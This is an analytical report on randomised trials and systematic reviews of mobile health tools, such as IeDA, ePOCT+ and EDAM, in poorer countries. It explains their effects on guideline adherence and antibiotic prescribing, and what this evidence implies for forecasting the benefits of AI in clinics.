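# What trials of mobile health tools in poorer countries predict about the benefits of AI

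## What were mobile health tools meant to do, and how is their effect measured?

Mobile health, or mHealth, is medical or public health work supported by phones, tablets or other mobile devices. From about 2005, governments, donors and university researchers introduced such tools in clinics and villages in low- and middle-income countries. They hoped that a cheap device could give nurses some of the knowledge and supervision that doctors provide in richer health services. Researchers tested many of the tools in randomised trials, which left a fairly full record of what happens when understaffed clinics start using software that gives medical advice. Developers are now bringing AI systems to the same kind of clinic for much the same purpose, so these trials are an obvious place to start when forecasting AI's benefits.

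### Too few doctors, and guidelines that staff know but do not follow

*Adherence to the integrated management of childhood illness guidelines* (Krüger, Heinzel-Gutenbrunner and Ali, 2017) used national surveys of clinics in four African countries, conducted between 2006 and 2010. At the time, Tanzania had 0.73 physicians per 10,000 people and Kenya had 1.7. Of the 1,890 consultations with sick children observed in Kenya, physicians carried out 89, nurses and midwives 758, and "non-physician clinicians" 987. In Kenya, these clinicians are typically clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. In many villages, people first see a community health worker, who has even less training and visits homes or runs a small health post.

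Africa still has a shortage of health workers. In *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026), the World Health Organization (WHO) put the region's health workforce at 46% of what it needs. The WHO also counted 943,000 trained health workers without jobs in 2024, so part of the problem is a lack of money for salaries, which mobile devices don't provide.

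In the 1990s, well before mobile health tools, WHO and the UN children's agency UNICEF responded to the lack of doctors by writing the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI). Its charts lead a health worker without a medical degree from a sick child's signs to a classification and a treatment. More than 100 countries adopted it, but health workers often did not follow it fully. The charts begin with danger signs, and Krüger and colleagues found that staff asked about all three of the signs they studied (inability to drink, vomiting everything, convulsions) for only 11% of children in Kenya and Namibia, 14% in Tanzania and 31% in Uganda. *A mixed methods protocol to evaluate the effect and cost-effectiveness* (Blanchet, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier evaluation in Burkina Faso, which found that staff classified 15% of children correctly.

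The evidence suggests that lack of knowledge is not the main reason health workers fail to treat patients correctly. *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness* (Clarke-Deelder, Amor Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) used data from 2013 to 2015 in which observers watched 2,212 visits in Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria, and interviewers tested the staff on imaginary patients. For dehydration, 77% of providers named the right treatment in the test, but only 51% of the dehydrated children received it. Lack of knowledge accounted for between none and 40% of the failures to treat correctly, depending on the country and disease. The test may overstate what staff knew, because in the Congolese version the interviewer read out possible treatments and the provider picked among them. Even so, a good part of the problem was a "know-do gap", in which people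 did not do what they knew they should.

Kenyan health workers interviewed for *Even if You Know Everything You Can Forget* (Jones, Wasunna and colleagues, 2012) explained why they skipped steps even after attending seminars. When the queue was long or they were alone in the clinic, they left out steps that seemed less clinical, such as telling a mother when to give the next dose. A device can help a worker who has forgotten a step, but it is much less clear that it can help one who has no time, and using it may take up more time.

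### Four kinds of tool

*mHealth innovations as health system strengthening tools* (Labrique, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2013) sorts mobile health tools into twelve applications, from birth registration to mobile payments. Four kinds are most relevant to this report.

Decision-support tools take a patient's details and advise a health worker on assessment, diagnosis, treatment or referral. Most apply *if…then* rules that programmers copy from a published guideline. The best-known large example is the Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA), which puts the IMCI charts on a tablet. The Swiss charity Terre des hommes built it with Burkina Faso's health ministry.

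Some mobile health tools send messages to patients' own phones. *The effect of an interactive weekly text-messaging intervention on retention* describes the WelTel service in western Kenya, which sent "Mambo?" ("How are you?" in Swahili) every Monday to women in a programme to prevent mother-to-child transmission of HIV. Each woman had 48 hours to answer "sawa" (okay) or "shida" (a problem), and the system forwarded reports of problems to a mobile phone for follow-up.

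Reminders repeat what health workers have already learned. In 2009 a Kenyan research team texted 119 health workers twice each working day for 26 weeks. The texts covered the same ten points from the national malaria guideline every week, each with a different proverb attached. Several recipients told Jones and colleagues that the proverbs kept them reading.

Registers track patients over time to show who is due for care. India's Mother and Child Tracking System enrols pregnant women and sends them and their health workers text reminders of check-ups and vaccinations.

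Many projects combined these functions, including ImTeCHO, an app for village health workers in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Costing and Cost-Effectiveness of a Mobile Health Intervention (ImTeCHO)* lists daily reminders of the services due, nine short videos for use on home visits, and a decision-support tool that shows a diagnosis and treatment plan. Combining functions makes sense for a health service, but it makes it difficult to tell which part caused any effect.

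### A child with a cough

Suppose a mother brings a two-year-old with a cough to a rural clinic in Burkina Faso. The nurse would work from paper charts like those in WHO's *Integrated management of childhood illness* (2014), an 80-page booklet, or, if she has a tablet, open a new record and go through the questions on the screen.

The nurse first checks whether the child is unable to drink, vomits everything, has had convulsions, or is lethargic or unconscious. If the child has any one of these danger signs, the nurse quickly finishes the rest of the assessment, gives any treatment needed before the journey, and refers the child urgently to hospital.

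If there is no danger sign, the nurse turns to the cough. Following *Assess and Classify sick child age 2 months up to 5 Years* (2019), she asks how long the child has had it, counts the child's breaths for one minute while the child is calm, looks for "chest indrawing" (the lower chest pulling inward with each breath in), and listens for wheezing and for stridor, a harsh sound when breathing in. At this age, 40 or more breaths a minute counts as fast; for a baby under twelve months, the threshold is 50. The nurse then assesses diarrhoea, fever and nutrition, and does a rapid blood test for malaria.

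The tablet displays its results only after that. According to *Large-scale implementation of electronic Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (eIMCI)*, the screen lists every classification that applies to the child, with the treatment for each, any need for referral, and advice for the mother, including when to come back. The software stores the record and sends it to a central server at least once a week.

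If the child's chest draws in and she has no danger sign, she has pneumonia that the clinic can treat. Under WHO's *Guideline on management of pneumonia and diarrhoea in children* (2024), she goes home with five days of the oral antibiotic amoxicillin. Under older practice, she would have been given injections in hospital.

The software makes the assessment more orderly and complete, but the nurse still has to examine the child and count the breaths. If she guesses 36 breaths a minute when the true figure is 48, the software will misclassify the child without warning. *Adherence to Integrated Management of Childhood Illnesses Guideline* reported that staff in South Sudan followed the guideline for only 9.9% of children with a cough or difficult breathing, and that counting breaths was among the steps they commonly missed.

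### What people promised

Early hopes for mobile health tools rested on the spread of mobile phones. By 2011, the world had over 5 billion mobile subscribers, more than 70% of them in low- and middle-income countries, and phone signals reached well past the electricity grid. In *mHealth*, a report that year on a survey of 114 countries, WHO wrote that mobile tools had "the potential to transform the face of health service delivery across the globe".

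Two years later, *Scaling Up mHealth* (Tomlinson, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, 2013), published in the medical journal *PLOS Medicine*, was much less enthusiastic. The World Bank had counted more than 500 mHealth studies, but Tomlinson and colleagues wrote that "we know almost nothing" about likely uptake or effectiveness. Most of the studies were pilots, which test a tool outside the normal service or on a smaller scale, and in Uganda most had gone no further. They wanted two good trials under favourable conditions and two under ordinary ones before any national roll-out, plus research on delivery and costs. No mHealth tool then met that standard. Tomlinson and colleagues attributed some of the enthusiasm to the "magical appeal" of mobile technology rather than to evidence. Global health workers from rich countries could imagine helping distant patients without long and exhausting journeys.

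Two weeks later, the journal's editors published *A Reality Checkpoint for Mobile Health* (2013). They agreed that better trials were needed, and complained that countries were ending up with separate systems that could not exchange data. But they also included the view that, because these tools work by changing how people behave, a trial that reports only whether a tool worked may leave a health ministry unsure why, or whether it would work in its own country.

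Labrique and colleagues went further, suggesting that planners start from a known obstacle to good care, choose a tool to remove it, and judge the tool by measures of how the service runs. This is a sensible way to choose a tool, but it has a weakness as a way to predict benefit, because removing one obstacle helps a patient only if no other obstacle prevents good care.

### From tool to recovery

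For the child with pneumonia to owe her recovery to the tablet, six things have to go right:

1. A working tool is in the clinic.
2. The health worker uses it for this child. The share of eligible consultations in which this happens is the tool's uptake.
3. The advice is right, which depends on the rules and on what the worker typed in.
4. The worker follows the advice. The share of recommendations that staff carry out is their adherence to advice.
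5. The family can get the treatment: the drug is in stock, or the hospital is within reach.
6. The treatment cures a child who would not have recovered with the usual care.

The share of children who get through all six steps is the product of the shares who get through each one. If 90% of the children who reach each step get through it, 53% get through all six. At 80% a step, 26% do. These numbers are invented, and the real losses differ from step to step, but they illustrate how a tool with no obvious fault can still have little effect.

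Each step can fail for different reasons. Terre des hommes planned to bring IeDA to eight districts in the trial but reached only four after funding and logistical problems. *Strengthening Delivery of Health Services Using Digital Devices* (Orton, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) notes that managers are often reluctant to give up paper records, so staff have to enter everything twice. It also explains that patients do not complete referrals because the clinic is too far away, the fare is too high, or the mother cannot leave her work or her other children.

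The IeDA trial measured several steps between giving staff a tool and improving children's health. Sarrassat, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI*, reported that staff in the tablet districts used the tool in 97% of consultations. They completed 79% of the assessment tasks, compared with 54% in the districts without it. Their classifications matched an expert nurse's for 79% of children, compared with 73%, and their prescriptions were correct for 77%, compared with 78%. The gain was large for assessment, modest for classification and absent for prescribing, partly because staff without tablets already handled common illnesses fairly well, which left little to improve. The researchers also judged each prescription against the treating nurse's own classification, so the right drug for a wrong diagnosis counted as correct.

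All of these are process outcomes, which measure what the health worker did. Health outcomes measure what happened to the patient, such as recovery, admission to hospital or death, and the IeDA trial measured none. Process outcomes are quicker and cheaper to collect, and a tool affects them directly. WHO (2019) told researchers to be realistic about how far digital tools can shift "distal health outcomes", because many other things affect them too. This advice is fair to the toolmakers, but a good process result is evidence of better health only to the extent that the remaining steps between the worker's actions and the patient's health also work.

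### Reading a trial

Most of the stronger studies are cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign whole clinics, districts or health workers either to get the tool or to continue with usual care. Randomising individual patients would not work well, because a nurse who learned something from the tablet would also use it when treating patients assigned to usual care. In the Kenyan reminder trial, Zurovac, Sudoi and colleagues randomised 107 rural health facilities (*The effect of mobile phone text-message reminders on Kenyan health workers' adherence*). Sarrassat and colleagues used a stepped-wedge trial, a variant in which every district is due to get the tool, but in a random order.

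In a before-and-after study, which is simpler, researchers measure care in one place, introduce the tool, and measure again. But other things change in the meantime. In Burkina Faso, staff carried out 18% of the danger-sign checks at the start of the IeDA trial, and the figure later reached 34% in the districts without the intervention. Some tablets had reached those districts early and were used in 9% of consultations, which probably explains part of the rise but not most of it. The government also made care free for young children midway through the trial. A before-and-after study in the tablet districts could not have separated such changes from the effect of the tool.

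If staff with a tool treat 60 of 100 children correctly and staff without it treat 40 of 100, the risk difference is the gap between the two shares, 20 percentage points. (Statisticians say "risk" even when the event is a good one.) The odds ratio compares the odds in each group, meaning the number of children treated correctly divided by the number who were not. The odds are 60/40, or 1.5, with the tool and 40/60, or 0.67, without it, and dividing the first by the second gives 2.25. The number of children treated correctly is only 1.5 times as high with the tool, though the odds ratio is easily misread as meaning 2.25 times. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two shares only when the event is rare, as deaths usually are.

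A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected a result. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals they calculated would contain the true effect, provided their assumptions hold. For the 200 imaginary children, the interval around 20 points runs from about 6 to 34. This calculation treats the children as independent, but in a cluster-randomised trial, children at the same clinic see the same one or two nurses, so their results tend to be similar. Sarrassat and colleagues allowed for this when they planned their trial by assuming that clustering doubles the variance. With the same allowance, the interval widens to about 1 to 39 points, which is compatible with either a very small effect or a very large one.

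Effects are harder to measure for rare events, which are often the fatal ones. In over 2,000 consultations after the baseline period, the IeDA researchers could compare only 41 children with a danger sign. Staff with tablets spotted the danger in 12 of 16 children (75%), and staff without tablets in 14 of 25 (56%). With so few children, this 19-point difference could easily be due to chance.

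## What do reviews of the whole body of trials find?

When one trial has too few patients to settle a question, as the IeDA trial did for danger signs, researchers can combine several trials. In a systematic review, they decide in advance which kinds of study to include, search databases for all of them, and check each one for flaws. If the studies are similar enough, researchers can also do a meta-analysis, which averages the results and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

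For years, reviews had almost no trials from poorer countries to combine. Free, Phillips and colleagues (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Mobile-Health Technologies to Improve Health Care Service Delivery Processes*, searched for trials up to September 2010 and found 32 that tested mobile devices as support for health workers, with 5,323 participants. All 32 took place in high-income countries, and several tested handheld computers on medical or nursing students. The benefits were modest. The review is now mainly of historical interest, but it gives an idea of how little evidence there was when WHO wrote hopefully about mobile tools in 2011.

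### Tools that follow patients over time

The largest recent review of trials is from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence by a common method. *Digital tracking, provider decision support systems, and targeted client communication* (Agarwal, Chin and colleagues, 2025) covers studies in which health workers used a mobile device to keep a record of each patient over time, and the tool also provided decision support, messages to patients, or both. The reviewers screened 18,331 titles and abstracts and kept 18 studies, 17 of them from low- and middle-income countries. Eleven were cluster-randomised, and the reviewers judged the other seven to be at high risk of bias.

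They rated each finding with a system called GRADE, which expresses how far a reader should trust an estimate. Findings from randomised trials start at "high", and reviewers lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- The trials had flaws that could bias the result. For example, nurses always know whether they have a tablet, and may work harder because researchers are watching.
- Different trials gave conflicting results.
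- The estimate is imprecise, usually because few people took part or few events occurred.
- The evidence is indirect, meaning that the patients, tools or outcomes differ from those the reviewers are interested in.
- Researchers may have left unfavourable results unpublished.

A "high" certainty rating means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. "Moderate" means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. "Low" means it may well be substantially different, and "very low" means it probably is. The review uses "probably" for findings rated moderate, "may" for low and "uncertain" for very low. These ratings are separate from the size of the effect, so a large effect can have low certainty.

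The table gives some of the main results from the randomised trials. A risk ratio (RR) is the share of people with the outcome in the group with the tool, divided by the share in the other group. For both the RR and the odds ratio (OR), 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Where | Effect of the tool (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home visit in the week after birth | India, 2 trials | 10 percentage points more (7 to 14) | Low |
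| Child fully vaccinated | India and China, 3 trials | 1 percentage point more (−2 to 5) | Low |
| Guideline followed for anaemia in pregnancy | Palestine | OR 1.88 (1.52 to 2.32) | Moderate |
| Guideline followed for abnormal foetal growth | Palestine | OR 0.59 (0.37 to 0.95) | Moderate |
| Adverse pregnancy outcome | Palestine | OR 0.99 (0.87 to 1.12) | Low |
| Baby weighing 2 kg or less | India | RR 0.53 (0.38 to 0.73) | Low |
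| New heart attack, stroke or similar event in people at high risk | India | OR 0.58 (0.42 to 0.80) | Low |
| Death within a year among stroke patients | China | RR 0.52 (0.28 to 0.96) | Low |
| Death among people with high blood pressure or diabetes | India | OR 0.61 (0.35 to 1.06) | Low |

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the tools led to "small or no outcome differences in most studies". They rated no finding as high certainty, and every moderate-certainty finding comes from one of two trials.

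One of those two, a trial of a register for antenatal care in Palestine, supplies nearly all the good evidence on whether staff follow guidelines. Clinics with the register did better on screening and managing anaemia, diabetes and high blood pressure. They did worse on abnormal foetal growth, although incomplete records may have distorted the growth result. Among 6,367 women, the rate of adverse pregnancy outcomes was almost identical with and without the register. The clinics used desktop computers, but the reviewers included the trial in their review of mobile tools because the same software runs on tablets.

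The most encouraging health results are in heart disease and stroke. In rural China, village doctors kept records of stroke patients in an app, hospital doctors could review the records, and patients received text messages about exercise and medication. Over a year, these patients had about half as many deaths as those receiving usual care and 55% fewer admissions for stroke. But among the 1,226 patients, systolic blood pressure was only 2.8 mmHg lower with the program, which seems too little to halve deaths by itself. The extra attention may have helped in other ways. The true effect on deaths could also be much smaller than the estimate, since the confidence interval runs from a 4% to a 72% reduction.

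In India, a trial with 8,642 people at high cardiovascular risk found a large fall in new cardiovascular events. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the whole confidence interval is well below 1. But the participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected what they reported, and the reviewers were uncertain whether more of them reached the target blood pressure. Another Indian trial, of a similar tool for people with high blood pressure or diabetes, found little or no difference in blood sugar, cholesterol or predicted ten-year cardiovascular risk. Together, the three trials make it plausible, but not the expected result, that a tool can save lives where patients already have a diagnosis and cheap drugs work.

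Similarly, the estimated reduction in low birthweight, of almost half, comes from the trial of ImTeCHO, the app for village health workers in Gujarat. Even though that trial had 8,230 participants, the reviewers were uncertain whether the app had any effect on stillbirths or on deaths of newborns and infants.

Low certainty applies to the disappointing results too. An interval of 0.87 to 1.12 for adverse pregnancy outcomes rules out a large benefit in those Palestinian clinics, but in many other cases "little or no difference" is a guess from one trial. Most outcomes in the review were measured in only one trial, and results for the few that the reviewers could pool varied a lot, partly because researchers had measured them over different periods. For a forecaster, the review is therefore closer to a list of separate experiments than to a single average effect with a margin of error.

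It is also hard to tell what the experiments tested. In some trials both groups received similar training and only the technology differed, while in others the group with the tool also got more training and resources. In one of the non-randomised Indian studies, the decision-support part of the app was switched off during the evaluation. In *Digital Health Interventions*, a map of the evidence by the World Bank and the research funder 3ie, Görgens, Cheikh and colleagues complain of "little conformity" in how researchers evaluate digital tools. This is a large part of why the results are hard to combine.

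### Advice without a patient register

The 2025 review left out tools that give advice but don't track patients. Cochrane's 2021 review, *Effect of decision-support tools on mobile phones on primary health care*, covers those. It reports on eight randomised trials comparing decision support on a mobile device with paper guidance or with none. Three of the trials were in the United States, and one each in India, China, Guatemala, Ghana and Kenya.

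The reviewers found only two randomised trials, with 185 participants between them, that tested whether the tools make health workers follow recommended practice more closely, and they rated the evidence very low. Developers promise this effect more often than any other, and projects had been running for about a decade by then.

Five trials with 69,767 participants measured patients' health. The tools probably made little or no difference to some health outcomes, and their effect on others, including deaths of mothers and newborns, was uncertain. People at risk of cardiovascular disease probably took their treatment more reliably but probably did not smoke less. The tools may have slightly increased patient satisfaction, based on one trial with 187 participants.

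Neither Cochrane review found any study that measured the staff time and money the tool required, health workers' satisfaction with it, or unintended harm. This is a serious omission for a forecast, because a nurse who finds a tool slow will stop using it, and the trials in the reviews can't show how often that happens.

WHO commissioned the review, published in 2021, to inform its 2019 guideline on digital health. In that guideline, WHO recommended decision support for health workers despite the weak evidence of benefit. Cochrane's *Mobile phone-based decision-support for healthcare workers in primary and community care* explains that WHO also considered acceptability, feasibility, resource use and fairness, and limited the recommendation to tasks already within the health worker's role. That is a defensible way to write a guideline, but the recommendation draws on the same trials, so a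 forecaster should not count it as further evidence that the tools improve health.

The two reviews also miss some of the best recent evidence, including the trials of ePOCT+ and TIMCI, later projects that tested decision support for sick children on a much larger scale. The 2021 review's search ended in October 2020, and the 2025 review's search covered only tools with a patient register, up to November 2022.

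### A review of 88 reviews

In *Use of Technology to Support Health Care Providers Delivering Care*, Craig, Lawford and colleagues (2025) carried out an umbrella review, which collects existing reviews instead of individual trials. They found 88 reviews of digital tools for health workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Sixty dealt with telemedicine (care or advice at a distance) and 17 with decision support.

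The 17 reviews broadly agreed that well-run decision support could help staff overcome obstacles to good care, but the certainty of the evidence was low. Some health workers found the software useful, but others felt it threatened their clinical skills or added to their workload. One result was a 33% fall in clinical errors with guidelines on a mobile device, but it came from a simulation, without the pressure of waiting patients. Across all the types of tool, Craig and colleagues found many projects that were short-lived, small or poorly matched to local conditions. They found no robust evidence on health outcomes, cost-effectiveness or whether services could keep the tools running.

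An umbrella review is useful for seeing what a field has studied but measures effects poorly. Several reviews may cover the same trial, so agreement among 17 reviews is much weaker evidence than agreement among 17 trials. The 2021 Cochrane review is one of the 17, and 25 of the 88 reviews also covered tools used in high-income countries.

### Mostly short, small pilots

All these reviews depend on the studies that researchers chose to run. Annette Brown, a researcher at the non-profit FHI 360, described those studies in its *What's wrong with the evidence for mHealth?*. She and her colleague Hannah Skelly had searched for impact evaluations (studies that estimate a tool's effect against a comparison group) of information technology in low- and middle-income countries. By August 2017 they had found 253, of which 147 concerned mobile health, far more than any other category. Despite its quantity,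 four features of this evidence make it a doubtful guide to a national service.

Of the 147 evaluations, 136 (92.5%) tested pilots that researchers had set up for the study. In a pilot, somebody from the project usually replaces a broken phone, retrains new staff and asks why a clinic has stopped sending data. A health ministry may do none of this. A pilot therefore estimates what a tool can do with good support. A forecast for ordinary services should start lower, but the pilots don't show how much lower.

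Many of the studies were too small to measure a modest benefit reliably. The median study had 328 participants. The mean was 761, but one study with more than 20,000 participants accounts for much of the difference. Suppose a study divides 328 patients equally between a tool and usual care, and half the patients in usual care get the right treatment. Chance alone will often produce a gap of several percentage points between the groups, and a gap must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. If the tool's true effect is 5 points, only about one such study in seven will find a significant gain, and each of those will report a gain at least twice the true one. Clustering makes this worse. Predictions based only on significant results from small studies will therefore greatly overstate the benefits, and studies of this size are nearly useless for measuring effects on deaths.

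The third problem is short follow-up. Half of the studies took their endline measurements at 17 weeks or less, and only 12 of the 147 measured anything after their endline. Brown points to the novelty effect, in which people respond to a new reminder and then learn to ignore it, as they do with phone notifications. A short study will overstate the lasting effect of such a tool. Short studies can also understate benefits, because staff may still be learning the software after four months, and a reduction in strokes takes longer than that to appear. For messages and reminders, I expect the fading of the effect to matter more.

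Only 16% of the studies gave any information about cost, even by Brown's generous count, though many cited cost-effectiveness as a motive. Without costs, a ministry can't tell whether tablets are a better use of money than more nurses or a steadier supply of drugs, so the trials are little help in predicting which tools governments will keep paying for. The more recent *Cost and Cost-Effectiveness of mHealth Interventions to Promote Uptake of Antenatal Care* covers seven cost-effectiveness studies, and all seven tools looked like good value, at $21 to $568 for each year of healthy life gained. But most of the studies modelled the health gains rather than observing them. Such modelling typically relies on the assumption that better care leads to better health, which the Palestinian trial failed to confirm.

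A small trial in Cameroon, which Brown uses as her example, has most of these weaknesses. Researchers sent four text messages a week to 45 people with HIV and compared them with 45 who got the usual care. After four weeks, 64.4% of the first group were taking their medicines as prescribed, against 44.2% of the second. The estimate of this 20-point difference is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 41 points. The patients' main reasons for missing doses were coming home late and working outdoors, followed by clinics running out of the drugs, which text messages can do little about. Forgetfulness ranked below these reasons.

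Brown's figures describe the field in 2017, and the 2025 Cochrane review by Agarwal and colleagues has a better sample of trials. It excluded small pilot and feasibility studies, many of its trials were large, and follow-up lasted up to two years. The trials that met these stricter criteria mostly found small differences or none. Forecasts should rely on them more than on the far more numerous short pilots.

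### Trials that nobody published

If researchers publish successes more readily than failures, a review of published trials will overstate the benefits. Reviewers often check for this with a funnel plot, a graph of each trial's result against its precision. Small trials should scatter evenly around the average, and a gap on the unfavourable side suggests that some are missing. Agarwal and colleagues planned to draw a funnel plot if they could pool more than ten trials, but they never pooled more than three, so the review contains no such test.

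A more direct method is to start from a register of trials and see which ones led to a paper. Al-Durra, Nolan and colleagues (2018), in *Nonpublication Rates and Characteristics of Registered Randomized Clinical Trials in Digital Health*, did this for 556 randomised trials on the American register ClinicalTrials.gov that finished between April 2010 and April 2013. They counted a trial as published only if a paper reported at least one of its main outcomes. Almost five years after the last trial finished, 150 (27%) were still unpublished. This is a smaller share than in medicine generally, where several studies have found that about half of trials go unpublished.

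The sample was worldwide, and trials outside the United States were more likely to be published, with odds 3.3 times as high. The problem may therefore be smaller in the countries where mobile health tools were mostly tried, though the count leaves out trials that nobody registered. Al-Durra and colleagues also did not know what the missing trials had found, and some may have stopped for lack of money or participants. If the missing 27% were similar in size to the others and had found no effect, a published average gain of 10 percentage points would shrink to roughly 7.3. That correction is noticeable, but smaller than the one that might be needed to account for the size and pilot status of the studies.

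Researchers can also publish a trial but leave out disappointing outcomes. Agarwal and colleagues checked for this by comparing papers with the plans researchers had registered beforehand. They judged the risk of such omissions to be low in eight of the 18 studies, high in two, and unclear in the other eight, often because there was no public plan to compare the paper with. Another 16 studies that met the review's criteria had no published results by February 2024.

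## Do decision-support tools change what health workers do?

A 2021 Cochrane review found only two small randomised trials of whether mobile decision support makes health workers follow recommended practice more closely. Researchers have since run much larger studies, mostly on sick children, and most of these measure whether the health worker prescribes an antibiotic. Staff make that decision in almost every consultation and often get it wrong. Most childhood coughs and fevers are viral, so antibiotics do not help, and overuse breeds resistant bacteria. Yet in Tanzania and many similar countries, more than half of the sick children who visit a clinic leave with an antibiotic.

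### A large fall in Tanzania

The best result so far comes from ePOCT+, a tablet tool that Swiss and Tanzanian researchers built for children under 15. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomised 40 government clinics, half to the tool and half to usual care, with 44,306 consultations over eleven months. Staff prescribed an antibiotic in 23.2% of the first visits they recorded on the tool, compared with 70.1% in the usual-care clinics. Adjusted for differences between clinics and patients, the reduction was 46 percentage points (95% interval 35 to 58). It was largest for children with coughs or trouble breathing, at 62 points.

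The trial tested a package, and the software was one part of it. The project also gave the tool clinics a blood test for C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation and tends to be higher in bacterial infections than in viral ones. It added a test for anaemia and a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. Project staff visited every two or three months, called or sent group messages three or four times a month, and circulated charts that let health workers compare their clinic's antibiotic prescribing with that of other clinics. The usual-care clinics got tablets for keeping records and the same refresher training in IMCI, but no advice or charts.

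Children seen with the tool received fewer antibiotics but did about as well as the others. A week after each visit, researchers asked the parents whether the child was better. They counted a clinical failure if the child had neither recovered nor improved, or had gone into hospital without a planned admission. The rate was 3.7% with the tool and 3.8% without. Tan and colleagues had decided beforehand to call the tool "noninferior" if the upper end of the confidence interval around the ratio of the two rates was below 1.3, and it was 1.10. Families did not make up for the missing antibiotics elsewhere, as about 7% of children in each group took some further medicine during the week.

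The 46-point figure leaves out every consultation for which staff recorded no treatment. These made up about a quarter of consultations in the tool clinics, because staff there could record a treatment only by working through the tool to the end, and 9% in the usual-care clinics. An analysis limited to patients who got the intended care, called "per-protocol", can overstate a tool's effect, because a nurse may skip the tablet when the queue is long or when she has already decided on amoxicillin. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps every patient in the group to which the trial assigned the clinic. Tan and colleagues did not know what the missing children had received, so they counted each of them as having had an antibiotic. On their counts, prescribing was then about 42% in the tool clinics and 73% in the others, and the adjusted difference was 34 points (26 to 42).

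The assumption is harsh, but the answer is probably close to the truth. If staff who skipped the tool instead prescribed antibiotics as often as their colleagues in the usual-care clinics, for 70% of children, the overall rate in the tool clinics would be 35%, a difference of 35 points. A forecast of the effect of handing out the tool across a health service should start from 35 points, because the 46-point difference covers only the consultations in which staff used it.

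### What observers saw in the consulting room

During part of the trial, clinical officers working for the researchers observed consultations with children under five, 225 in nine clinics with the tool and 225 in nine usual-care clinics. Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2024) reported in *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* that staff with the tool checked 46% of 14 key IMCI symptoms and signs, compared with 26% for staff without it. Adjusting for differences between the clinics and their staff reduced the gap to 15 percentage points (5 to 25).

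This is an improvement on a very poor standard. Even with the tablet, staff asked about convulsions for only 33% of children and counted the breaths of only 29% of those who needed it. The software required an entry for each of these signs before staff could move on, and they used it from start to finish in 95% of the observed consultations. They must often have entered an answer without asking the question or taking the measurement, so the software's advice was based partly on guesses. Tan and colleagues point out that an experienced clinician may reasonably skip checking for danger signs in a child who is smiling and playing in the room. That is fair for most children with a runny nose, but staff who ask about danger signs less than half the time will sometimes miss the rare child who has one.

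Prescribing changed far more than examination did. The observers saw staff give antibiotics to 37.3% of children in the tool clinics and 76.4% in the others. The decision about antibiotics matched the clinician's own diagnosis in 82% of cases with the tool and 51% without. As in the IeDA trial in Burkina Faso, the right treatment for a wrong diagnosis counts as a match. Better examination cannot explain most of such a large drop in antibiotic use. The software's stricter rules, the blood test and the project's attention to antibiotics are more likely causes.

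The observers also provide a check on the main trial, in which health workers reported their own prescribing. The observers' figure for the tool clinics was 37%, compared with 23% in the trial, but about half of that gap arises because the observers watched only under-fives, on certain days, in a sample with a higher share of larger health centres. A fairer comparison is with the records staff made in the same clinics, on the same days, for children of the same age. In those records, the prescribing rate was 30.6% in the tool clinics and 67.8% in the usual-care clinics. The observers' figures were still 7 points higher in the tool clinics and 9 points higher in the usual-care clinics.

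Tan and colleagues suspect that some staff left antibiotics out of their records, which seems the most plausible explanation. Chance alone could also produce a 7-point gap, because there were few children and the two sets only partly overlapped: staff in the tool clinics recorded 294 consultations on those days, and the observers saw 225. However, the records show less prescribing than the observers saw in both groups. The observers' presence is a poor explanation, because a nurse being watched is more likely to prescribe fewer antibiotics than more. Under-recording hardly changes the estimated effect, which is 37 points in the records and 39 by observation. But a ministry that tracked prescribing only through the tablets would somewhat underestimate how often its clinics prescribe antibiotics.

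### The same tool in Rwanda

*Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ePOCT+ in 32 health centres in western Rwanda. Sixteen centres had the tool from the start, and the other sixteen gave usual care for five months before they got it. The researchers did not randomise the centres because they wanted to roll the tool out gradually, as a government would. The two groups may therefore have differed in ways that statistical adjustment could not remove. But the design also shows what happened when the second group switched from usual care to the tool.

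In the consultations that staff recorded fully, they prescribed antibiotics to 70.5% of children under usual care and 24.5% with the tool. When the usual-care clinics switched to the tool, their rate fell to 27.5%. If every unrecorded consultation is assumed to have ended in an antibiotic prescription, the rates are 80% under usual care, 43% in the clinics that started with the tool, and 53% in the clinics that switched to it. Kulinkina and colleagues think the true reduction is nearer to these cautious figures. In the clinics that started with the tool, recorded prescribing rose only from 24.5% to 28.3% over the second five months, so most of the effect lasted at least that long.

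Hospital admissions were higher among children from the clinics with the tool. Within a week, 1.9% of them had gone into hospital, against 1.1% of those under usual care. The researchers suspect that the first group of clinics already had sicker children, since they found no clear difference among children treated with the tool when the second group switched. That may be right, but among all the children they followed up, including those treated without the tool, admissions also rose after the switch, from 1.05% to 1.47%. Staff may have been finding more children who needed a hospital, or some children may have got worse because they received fewer antibiotics. This design cannot distinguish either explanation from ordinary differences between clinics and seasons.

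### Smaller effects elsewhere

In Cambodia, a tool with similar components had no detectable effect on antibiotic prescribing. Wynberg, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing*, randomised 30 health centres in Battambang province to usual care or to EDAM. EDAM combines a checklist of danger signs and symptoms with a pulse oximeter and, for patients with a suspected upper respiratory infection, a CRP test. The trial enrolled 4,752 patients, including adults, with a current or recent fever. Staff prescribed antibiotics to 56.1% of patients with the tool and 60.5% without it. After adjustment, prescribing was 5 percentage points lower with the tool, and the interval ran from 24 points lower to 15 points higher.

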